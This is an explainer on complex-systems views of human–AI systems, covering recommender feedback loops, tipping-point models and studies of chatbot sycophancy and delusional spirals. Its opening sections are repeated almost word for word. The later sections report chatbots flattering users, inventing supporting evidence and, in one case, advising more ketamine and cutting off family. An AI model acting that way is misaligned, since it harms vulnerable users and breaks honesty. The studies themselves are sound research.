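# Complex-systems and ecological frameworks for human–AI systems

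## What does it mean to treat people and AI as one complex system?

Complex-systems research on AI studies people, AI systems and institutions as parts of one system, each affecting the others. Its vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of quantities that change over time), ecology and network science. Computer scientists, sociologists and lawyers use terms such as feedback loop, attractor and cascade to discuss subjects as different as online shopping and international regulation. The older term *sociotechnical system* also describes people, institutions and technology that researchers analyse together because their behaviour depends on one another.

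For many purposes, an engineer can test the software alone and a psychologist can study the user alone, but online shops are one example where studying them separately fails.

### A recommender that retrains on its customers' choices

A shop's recommender uses patterns in past purchases to rank products for each customer. Customers buy some of the products near the top, and the shop retrains the recommender on those purchases, so the new training data partly reflect the old rankings. Researchers call this process, in which people and AI shape each other, human–AI coevolution.

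In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of interaction between customers and a recommender, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. A simulated customer picks from the recommender's top twenty items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer chooses without the recommender, by a rule that favours popular products and past purchases. The program retrains the recommender at the end of each simulated month. The team measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all of them are of a single item.

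When the team held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same customers month by month, individual diversity fell throughout the two years, at every adoption rate and on both datasets. At the end of that period, customers with higher adoption rates still generally had more evenly spread purchases than those with lower rates, which can make the recommender look as if it broadens people's taste. This pattern was strong on Last.fm and weak on Amazon. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), from largely the same team a few months earlier, had concluded that the loop broadens individual purchases.

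The newer paper reports the decline at every adoption rate tested, with a similar slope, including at zero, where nobody follows the recommender. So the recommender cannot be the only cause of the narrowing and may not be the main one. The customers' own rule draws 40% of its candidate items from what the customer bought before, which creates a feedback loop even without the recommender.

The recommender's effect is much clearer in the total across all customers, at least on Amazon. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all sales was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. The usual test of a model on its own would not have shown this, because it treats customers as fixed, hiding some of their later purchases and checking whether the recommender predicts them. On that test, SpectralCF and another algorithm, ItemKNN, had similar precision on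 the Amazon data (about 10% and 8% of their top ten items were right), but in the feedback loop they were at opposite extremes for the change in concentration. Measuring catalogue coverage, another static test, would have given some warning, since ItemKNN's recommendations covered 61% of the catalogue and SpectralCF's under 2%.

A study of individual customers would also have missed this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three customers make four purchases each. The first buys only A, the second only B and the third only C, so the shop sells four of each product. Then a recommender suggests A to everyone, and the second and third customers each switch two purchases to it. Those two customers now buy a wider range than before, but the shop's sales have become more concentrated, with eight of A and two each of B and C.

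Something like this happened at a large North American retailer, where Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomized experiment with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The experiment compared collaborative filters, which recommend what "customers who bought this also bought", with no recommendations. The filters reduced overall sales diversity, even though individual customers could buy a wider range of products, because similar customers explored the same new products. Niche products sold more in absolute terms but lost market share. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had proposed that recommenders can reduce sales diversity because a recommender based on past sales cannot recommend products with hardly any sales.

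*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the reverse from a field experiment at Spotify, where personalized podcast recommendations cut individual diversity by 11.51% and raised overall diversity by 5.96%. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Spotify's control group received recommendations of popular podcasts, which already steer listeners toward the same shows. Still, the feedback loop's effect on diversity depends on the algorithm, the market and what it is compared with.

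### When the parts need studying together

The standard definition of a complex system comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes one roughly as "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". For Simon, the whole is more than the sum of its parts in the pragmatic sense that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer what the whole will do. *Emergence* has the same modest sense in work on human–AI systems. An emergent property belongs to the whole and results from the parts' interaction, but no part has it alone. The concentration of sales in the three-customer example is one such property.

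## What does it mean to treat people and AI as one complex system?

Complex-systems research on AI studies people, AI systems and institutions as parts of one system in which each part affects the others. Its vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of quantities that change over time), ecology and network science. Computer scientists, sociologists and lawyers use terms such as feedback loop, attractor and cascade to discuss subjects as different as online shopping and international regulation. The older term *sociotechnical system* also refers to people, institutions and technology that researchers analyse together because their behaviour depends on one another.

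For many purposes, an engineer can test the software alone and a psychologist can study the user alone, but online shops are one example where studying them separately fails.

### A recommender that retrains on its customers' choices

A shop's recommender uses patterns in past purchases to rank products for each customer. Customers buy some of the top-ranked products, and the shop retrains the recommender on those purchases, so the new training data partly reflect the old rankings. Researchers call this mutual influence human–AI coevolution.

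In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of interaction between customers and a recommender, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. A simulated customer picks from the recommender's top twenty items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise follows their own rule, which favours popular products and past purchases. The program retrains the recommender at the end of each simulated month. The team measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a single item.

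When the team held the adoption rate fixed and followed the customers month by month, individual diversity (how evenly a customer's purchases were spread) fell throughout, at every adoption rate and on both datasets. Comparing customers only at the end of the two years can suggest that the recommender broadened their taste, because those with higher adoption rates generally had more evenly spread purchases, strongly so on Last.fm and weakly on Amazon. Largely the same team had concluded a few months earlier, from a similar simulation of the Amazon data, that the loop broadens individual purchases (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*).

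The newer result needs some care too, because the paper reports that the decline followed similar paths at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows the recommender. So the recommender cannot be the only cause of the narrowing and may not be the main one. Even without it, there is a feedback loop, because the customers' own rule draws 40% of its candidate items from what the customer bought before.

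Total sales respond to the recommender much more clearly, at least on Amazon. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all sales was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. A study of the model alone could easily have missed this, because the usual test checks whether the recommender predicts hidden later purchases and assumes that recommendations don't change what customers buy. On that test, SpectralCF and another algorithm, ItemKNN, had similar precision on the Amazon data (about 10% and 8% of their top ten items were right), yet in the feedback loop they were at opposite extremes in how they changed the concentration of sales. A static test of catalogue coverage would have given some warning, since ItemKNN's recommendations covered 61% of the catalogue and SpectralCF's under 2%.

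A study of single customers would also have missed it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three customers make four purchases each. The first buys only A, the second only B and the third only C, so each product sells four times. Then a recommender suggests A to everyone, and the second and third customers each switch two purchases to it. Both now buy a wider range than before, but the shop's sales have become less even, with eight of A and two each of B and C.

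Something like this happens in real shops. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. They compared collaborative filters ("customers who bought this also bought") with no recommendations. With the filters, individual customers could buy a wider range of products, but overall sales diversity fell because similar customers explored the same new products. Niche products sold more in absolute terms but lost market share. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had proposed a mechanism: a recommender that works from past sales cannot recommend a product with hardly any.

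A field experiment at Spotify found the reverse. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports that personalized podcast recommendations cut individual diversity by 11.51% and raised overall diversity by 5.96%. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Spotify's control group was recommended popular podcasts, which already steers listeners toward the same shows. Still, the feedback loop's effect on diversity depends on the algorithm, the market and what the recommendations are compared with.

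### When the parts need studying together

Later writers quote Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system, given in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), as roughly "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Simon said that the whole is then more than the sum of its parts in a pragmatic sense, meaning that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer what the whole will do. *Emergence* is best read just as modestly, as a property that results from the parts' interaction and that no part has on its own. The lopsided sales in the three-customer example are emergent in this modest sense.

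Simon also worked out when a scientist may study the parts separately. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles within each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

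The shop fits this picture up to a point. Within a month the ranking model doesn't change, so a researcher can study how customers respond to it. Over twenty-four retrainings, the model and the customers can no longer be treated separately. Treating people and AI as one system therefore assumes that the links between them are strong over the period of interest, which can be false. Systems theory isn't needed to study a translation tool that its maker never retrains and that hardly changes how its users write. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adopts Simon's definition and draws the system's boundary very wide, to include AI systems, the process that develops them and the environments in which they operate. Researchers would need to check case by case whether the links are strong across all of these.

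In a *complex adaptive system*, the parts change their behaviour in response to one another and to the results. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines such systems by components that "adapt or learn as they interact". Customers form habits, sellers try to raise their rankings and the shop retrains its model, so an intervention that worked last year may be acting on parts that behave differently this year. A mechanical watch with a thousand parts is complicated but not complex in this sense, because a watchmaker can take it apart, study each wheel and predict what a change will do.

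Poli, in *A Note on the Difference Between Complicated and Complex Social Systems*, argues that the difference is one of type, not degree, and *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) agrees. Simon's building suggests a difference of degree, since walls can have any thickness. Adaptation is the stronger reason to see a difference in type, because the parts of a complicated system such as a watch don't adapt. Its wheels don't change shape in response to how the owner reacts to the time.

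### Loops and their gain

A *feedback loop* is a chain of cause and effect in which a change ends up affecting the thing that first changed. A reinforcing loop enlarges the change, while a balancing loop reduces it, the textbook example being a thermostat. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a feedback loop involving algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, which moves prices, and the new prices feed into the next predictions.

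*Loop gain* is the fraction of a deviation that returns after one trip around the loop. Suppose a product gets 100 extra sales by luck, and retraining on those sales brings 50 more the next month. The gain is 0.5. If it stays constant, the following months bring 25, then 12.5, and the total approaches 200 extra sales. For a constant gain g between 0 and 1, a single deviation adds up to 1/(1 − g) times its original size. At a gain of 1 or more, each addition is at least as large as the last, and the total keeps growing until something else limits it.

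A reinforcing loop does not have to grow indefinitely. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, the concentration of sales rose quickly at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as a sign that it was approaching saturation.

### An office that delegates decisions

The remaining terms are easiest to fix with one equation. It is an illustration, and every number in it is invented. Let x be the share of an office's decisions that the staff delegate to an AI system, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Here x is the *state variable*, a measurable quantity whose value describes the system at a given moment. Suppose it changes at the rate

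dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

where r sets the speed. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when almost nobody delegates, because there are few examples to copy, and again when almost everything is already delegated. The last factor sets the direction. Below 40% the pressures against delegation win (colleagues distrust the odd ones out, say, and the paperwork assumes a human). Above 40% the pressures in favour win. With r = 1 per month the rates are these:

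| Share delegated | Change per month, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −3.2 |
| 0.35 | −1.1 |
| 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.45 | +1.2 |
| 0.70 | +6.3 |
| 1 | 0 |

An office that starts at 0.35 drifts down towards 0 and passes 0.10 after about ten months, while one that starts ten percentage points higher, at 0.45, climbs towards 1 and passes 0.90 after about eleven months.

The states 0 and 1 are *attractors*, which means the system approaches them from many starting points and returns to them after small disturbances. (An attractor can also be a recurring pattern, such as a regular cycle.) The *basin of attraction* of 0 is every starting point below 0.4, and the basin of 1 is every starting point above 0.4. The value 0.4 is the *tipping point*, beyond which the system moves to a different attractor. An office at exactly 0.4 would stay there, but any push away from it would grow.

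The tipping point comes entirely from the last factor, (x − 0.4). If that factor is replaced with 1, delegation always leads to more delegation, and every office that starts above 0 ends at 1. There is then only one attractor and no tipping point. Anyone who claims that a real office or society has a tipping point is claiming that some mechanism pushes it one way below a threshold and the other way above it, and ought to be able to name that mechanism.

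Even if the threshold existed, it would be hard to find. Offices at 0.38 and 0.42 head toward opposite outcomes, but each moves by only about half a percentage point in the first month, and an audit of 100 decisions has a standard error of nearly five points. Staff who hear that the threshold is 40% may also change their behavior, so that the forecast no longer describes the system. *Social Physics* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem and lists it among the obstacles to predicting critical transitions.

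Holland had a more fundamental objection. He thought fixed points and attractors were of limited help in understanding how complex adaptive systems develop. The office equation illustrates one possible reason. It holds the 0.4 constant, but real staff learn, managers rewrite procedures and vendors change the product. The equation describes the office only while these changes are slow compared with changes in x.

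Three terms apply to larger systems. A *cascade* is a failure or behaviour that spreads from one part of a network to others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that takes down internet equipment, after which the loss of the internet causes further power cuts. *Monoculture* means that many users or services rely on the same or closely related models. It can make a cascade worse, but it is a separate hazard, because a hundred services built on one faulty model can fail at the same time without affecting each other. *Lock-in* is a state of society that is very hard to leave once reached. The office at full delegation is a small analogue, since it returns to full delegation after any cut that leaves x above 0.4.

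### Where the vocabulary came from

The idea that feedback is a principle common to machines and organisms comes from cybernetics, especially Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) and W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952). In 1962, Simon described cybernetics as "if not a theory, at least a point of view", and a fruitful one. Around the time of Ashby's book, British researchers studying coal mining found that the success of new machinery depended on how well it fitted the miners' work groups. The sociotechnical approach to work grew out of this research.

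Jay Forrester's system dynamics followed in 1961. According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026), it brought feedback, accumulation and delay into the study of firms, along with policy resistance, where the system's own response defeats a well-meant measure. In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling contributed resilience, meaning how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to a different regime. For the office at full delegation, that disturbance is a drop of 60 percentage points. John Holland and others around the Santa Fe Institute later made adaptation central to the subject.

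Work in this tradition began to study AI in its own right with "Machine behaviour" (2019), in which Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals, by how they behave in their environments. A recent successor, "Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence" (2026), sets out six research directions for mixed societies of humans and AI, including delegation.

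### Metaphor, causal map, measured model

Writers vary widely in how literally they use these terms. Simon warned at the outset that metaphor and analogy "can be helpful, or they can be misleading", depending on whether the likeness is significant or superficial.

The loosest way to treat people and AI as one complex system is as a metaphor. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, recommend building AI principles into human-rights institutions, in the hope of "gently coaxing the system back into its basin of attraction" when risks emerge. The recommendation may well be sound, but the metaphor identifies no state variable, so nobody could check which basin the world is in or how close it is to the edge. LaForge and colleagues call complexity a useful heuristic and leave open whether it can yield specific governance strategies, which seems about right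 for this use. People also disagree about whether such language does harm.

A causal map commits its author to more, because it shows which factors influence which, where the influences form loops and where delays occur. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers use system dynamics to draw such a map together with the people whom a product will affect. For software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, the map would have to include how judges, defendants and their families make decisions, as well as the software's inputs and outputs. A critic can dispute any arrow on the map, but the map cannot show which of two opposed loops is stronger. In the office, one loop runs from delegation to imitation to more delegation, and another runs from delegation to distrust to less delegation. A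 map with both loops is correct at every value of x, but it doesn't show that the balance between them changes at 0.4.

That requires a model with measured variables, such as the recommender simulation. The Gini coefficient has a formula, the starting values come from purchase records, and another team can rerun the code and get a different answer. The simulation can still mislead because its adoption rate never changes and its customers' shopping habits are invented, but a reader can identify the faulty assumption and change it.

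Equations alone do not meet this standard. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models society as a network of humans and AI agents. Each agent has variables for the stability of its resources, psychological trust and social legitimacy, and each AI agent has another for how freely it may develop. Unlike purchases, legitimacy has no natural unit of count, so testing a predicted tipping point in it would first require a procedure that assigns the same number to the same institution whoever does the measuring.

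## What happens when a person and an AI system keep influencing each other?

A person who often consults an AI system can pick up some of its errors. The system can also pick up some of the person's, either because its developer retrains it on users' data or because its replies depend on the conversation so far. Whether the errors stay small depends on the loop gain, the factor by which an error grows or shrinks each time it passes from one to the other and back.

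The shop's 100 lucky sales were a single deviation. Suppose instead that a new bias b0 enters in every round and that a fraction g of the previous round's bias, the gain, returns. The bias in round n is then

bₙ = b0 + g · bₙ₋₁

The bias stops changing when b = b0 + g · b, which gives b = b0/(1 − g). In an invented example where b0 is 3 percentage points, the bias settles at 6 points if g is 0.5 and at 30 points if g is 0.9. The two loops would be hard to tell apart early on, since the bias in the second round is 4.5 points in one and 5.7 in the other. The weaker loop gets 90% of the way to its final value within four rounds, while the stronger one takes 22. If g is exactly 1, the bias grows by 3 points every round, and if g is above 1, it grows by more each time, until something else limits it.

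The gain (g) is how far the AI system's bias moves for each point of bias in the person, multiplied by how far the person's bias moves for each point of bias in the AI system. If a system triples people's bias but people adopt only a tenth of the system's bias, the loop is still weak (g = 0.3). So a study that measures only one of these effects, as many do, can't show whether a bias will keep growing.

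### Sad faces and moving dots

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured people's influence on an AI system and its influence on people, but for only one cycle. Their experiments included 1,401 people in total. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of twelve faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy photographs, so the researchers knew the right answer, which was "more sad" for exactly half of the arrays.

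They then trained a convolutional neural network (a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples) on the group's 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people judged arrays alone for 150 trials and then did 300 more with the network. In each of those 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. In a parallel version without AI, a second group of people took the network's place by studying the first group's answers, and a third group then worked with the second group's answers.

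| Who judged the faces | Share called "more sad" |
| --- | --- |
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on the first group | 65.3% |
| New people, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| New people, while working with the network | 56.3% (61.4% in the last of six blocks) |
| People trained on the first group | 54.8% |
| New people, before working with human answers | 50.6% |
| New people, while working with human answers | 51.5% |

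The figures for the new people include only answers they gave before seeing the other answer to the same array, so these people had learned the bias, not just copied it. The rise in the human-only version was small enough to be due to chance.

Both the network's answers and the "AI" label contributed. When the researchers presented the network as another person, the share reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%, although human answers labeled as human had no effect.

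The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the array barely helps predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, both with a 3-point tilt towards "sad". The network's bias was also 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but when they were otherwise random, it classified every array as sad, a bias of 50 points.

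The table does not provide a reliable estimate of the gain, g. Dividing the new people's average bias of about 6 points by the first group's 3 gives a g of about 2, which would mean runaway growth. But nobody trained a second network on the new people's answers, and the check with artificial labels shows that the network's link has no fixed strength. The formula also assumes that new bias enters steadily, whereas the first group's own bias fell from 6.7 points in the first block to 1.9 in the later ones, apparently because practice corrected it.

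A second experiment shows that people can learn accuracy as well as bias from an AI system. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen moved from left to right, first alone and then alongside three algorithms. One algorithm was always right, one was too high by 25 percentage points on average, and one was noisy. With the biased algorithm, people's own bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-ups where people worked with a single algorithm for longer, both effects were larger and grew over time. The algorithms followed fixed rules and could not respond to the participants, so this experiment measured only how the AI influenced people.

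The same is true of a third experiment, which used images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of them. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the images and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

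### Case reports and chat logs

A feedback loop can form between a user and a chatbot without any retraining, because the chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, including the user's messages. The worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate their views. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

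In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case from press reports and cites almost 300 others documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Such reports show that people have become deluded while using chatbots heavily, but not how often this happens or whether they would have become ill anyway.

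In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) give a clinical account of how a user and a chatbot might reinforce a suspicion. Two of them had seen similar patients in British mental health clinics. In their account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. This feels to the user like confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, so the user states the suspicion more firmly, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely, which makes frequent or long conversations with a chatbot more likely. The researchers say that many aspects of their proposal are speculative.

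The title uses a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classical cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to a close companion who is not psychotic, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a good objection to the name, but it doesn't count against the loop, which requires only that the chatbot's text follows the user's and that the user takes it seriously. The paper's more important point for the evidence is that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in these cases are suffering from.

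Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of such conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group, and had a language model label the messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

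These logs include messages from both the person and the chatbot, but they don't show cause and effect. Affectionate messages may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may write more of them. The team also left out logs without signs of delusion, so there is no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and the percentages can't be generalized to all chatbot users.

### Simulated conversations

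Dohnány and colleagues tested their account with 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the employee wondering whether colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. A third copy rated the paranoia of every message from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in one speaker's message predicted higher paranoia in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to employee and 0.450 from employee to chatbot.

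This is one of the few studies to measure both links over repeated exchanges. The product of the two coefficients is only about 0.17, which would be a weak loop, but it leaves out how much of each side's paranoia persists from one turn to the next. No human took part, which is a bigger problem. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia, so part of the amplification came from those instructions.

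Chandra and colleagues took a more abstract approach. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and begins at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

1. She voices an opinion at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
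2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

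Each reply either multiplies or divides the odds she gives the falsehood by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes twelve more replies for it than against it.

These settings imply a tipping point. If p is her belief in the falsehood, the next reply supports it with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π), which is more than one half when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. The tipping point is therefore 52.5% for π = 0.8 and 60% for π = 0.5. When π is below about 0.17, there is none, because the replies favour the truth on average whatever she believes. When π = 0.8, a single misleading reply at the start takes her from 50% to 60%, and later replies then tend to push her further from the truth, though they can still bring her back by chance.

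Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but occurred in half the conversations when π was 1. Even at π = 0.1, they were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. For comparison, the team simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user said. It also caused spirals, but fewer, and the difference is the effect of the feedback.

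The team then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that could select facts but not invent them. This helped, but spirals still became more common as π rose. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence happens to support the falsehood, and the chatbot can pick it. By the same calculation as before, the tipping point at π = 0.8 rises from 52.5% to 76%, which reduces the user's risk but does not eliminate it.

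The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she estimated π during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer but stayed above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the sycophancy was obvious enough for her to discount the replies. With both remedies together, spirals still became more common as π rose. The informed user did worse with the factual chatbot than with the one that invented facts, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts.

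Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist spirals. That holds only for people who, like the ideal user, learn everything from the chatbot. A real person may also ask a doctor or read a newspaper, and some people trust chatbots less. The model shows that sycophancy can produce spirals even when the user reasons correctly, but not how often this happens in practice.

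### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. They first showed mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from the hypothesis a user has just stated, users as a group get no closer to the truth, while each one becomes more confident in their own hypothesis. Participants then tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people would guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another example from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1.

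| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on examples (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants using the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm. When the chatbot flattered participants but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% of participants found the rule. So the choice of examples may matter more here than the tone. The experiment gives causal evidence that the chatbot influences the person. It does not give the same evidence that the person influences the chatbot, because the researchers either set the chatbot's behaviour themselves or, in the default condition, inferred from the results that it was choosing confirming examples.

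The main evidence against the feared effect comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which measured both ends with 1,510 people. Each participant faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest a sum. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to talk first for about three minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

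The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

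Sycophancy did push people in the direction the researchers feared. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, though it was still no larger than among people who had no conversation. Their explanation is that the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. People who had talked to it did somewhat better on tasks with a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. In the rule game, by contrast, the chatbot's examples were the only new information, so participants had nothing to correct a biased selection.

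Other experiments compare more sycophantic chatbots with less sycophantic ones. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of its users' wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 *Science* paper in which Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict and more trusting of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues used an anti-sycophantic chatbot for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether using a sycophantic chatbot is worse than using none.

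The experiment's result doesn't rule out spirals either. Its conversations averaged nine messages and were about low-stakes decisions, while the users in Moore's logs averaged about 20,000 messages each, often about love, persecution or cosmic discovery. Loops with low and high gain can look much the same in the first few rounds. The experiment does make it unlikely that ordinary chatbot advice entrenches most people's views, or that sycophancy alone is enough to explain the delusions in the logs.

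### What interrupts the loop

Because the gain is a product, weakening either link reduces it. Evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion breaks the link from person to AI. This had the largest effect in the rule game, where random examples led to five times as many discoveries as the default chatbot. The confidence of participants who saw random examples also fell by more than half the scale in three rounds, which a company might not want for its users. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so companies may benefit little from adding more flattery.

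Warnings act on the other link, by making people discount what the chatbot tells them, but there is weaker evidence that they work. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling. In the experiment with moving dots, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though both had influenced them equally. People who underestimate an influence are unlikely to correct for it fully.

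Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages from the chatbot's input, which should interrupt the loop unless the product stores memories between conversations. None of these experiments tested whether it does, and a determined user can get around it. One user in Moore's logs asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations.

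## What happens when AI systems learn from data they helped to create?

A chatbot that picks up one user's suspicions during a conversation mainly affects that user. When a company retrains a model on its users' behaviour, it creates a slower but far larger feedback loop, because the model learns from everyone it has already influenced and then influences them again.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a field of research around this loop. The shop that retrains its recommender on its customers' purchases is one example, but the paper's term "recommender" also covers navigation apps and chatbots.

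The article is a perspective piece with no new data, but it establishes that the loop exists, almost by definition, wherever a company trains on choices that its own product has influenced. It also makes a good case that hardly anyone has measured the loop. Typical datasets record what users chose but not what the platform had recommended, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain.

The rest of Pedreschi and colleagues' paper is a research programme. They want records of the recommendations, users' reactions and retraining in every round of the loop. They also want platforms to let outside researchers change a recommender's settings and set up control groups. They hypothesise that coevolution may deepen inequality and polarisation, and they make a political proposal that society should spread the ownership of recommenders more widely.

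Their examples vary in how much of the feedback loop they include. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where residents could not get out of their driveways. This shows that recommendations can change traffic, but not how the changed traffic affected later recommendations. A simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues includes the full loop. Each day, officers go to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they discover there become data for the next prediction. The program keeps sending them back to the same districts, and its estimates of crime diverge from the historical record. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes further deployments to a district less likely as crimes discovered there enter the data.

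### When retraining settles down

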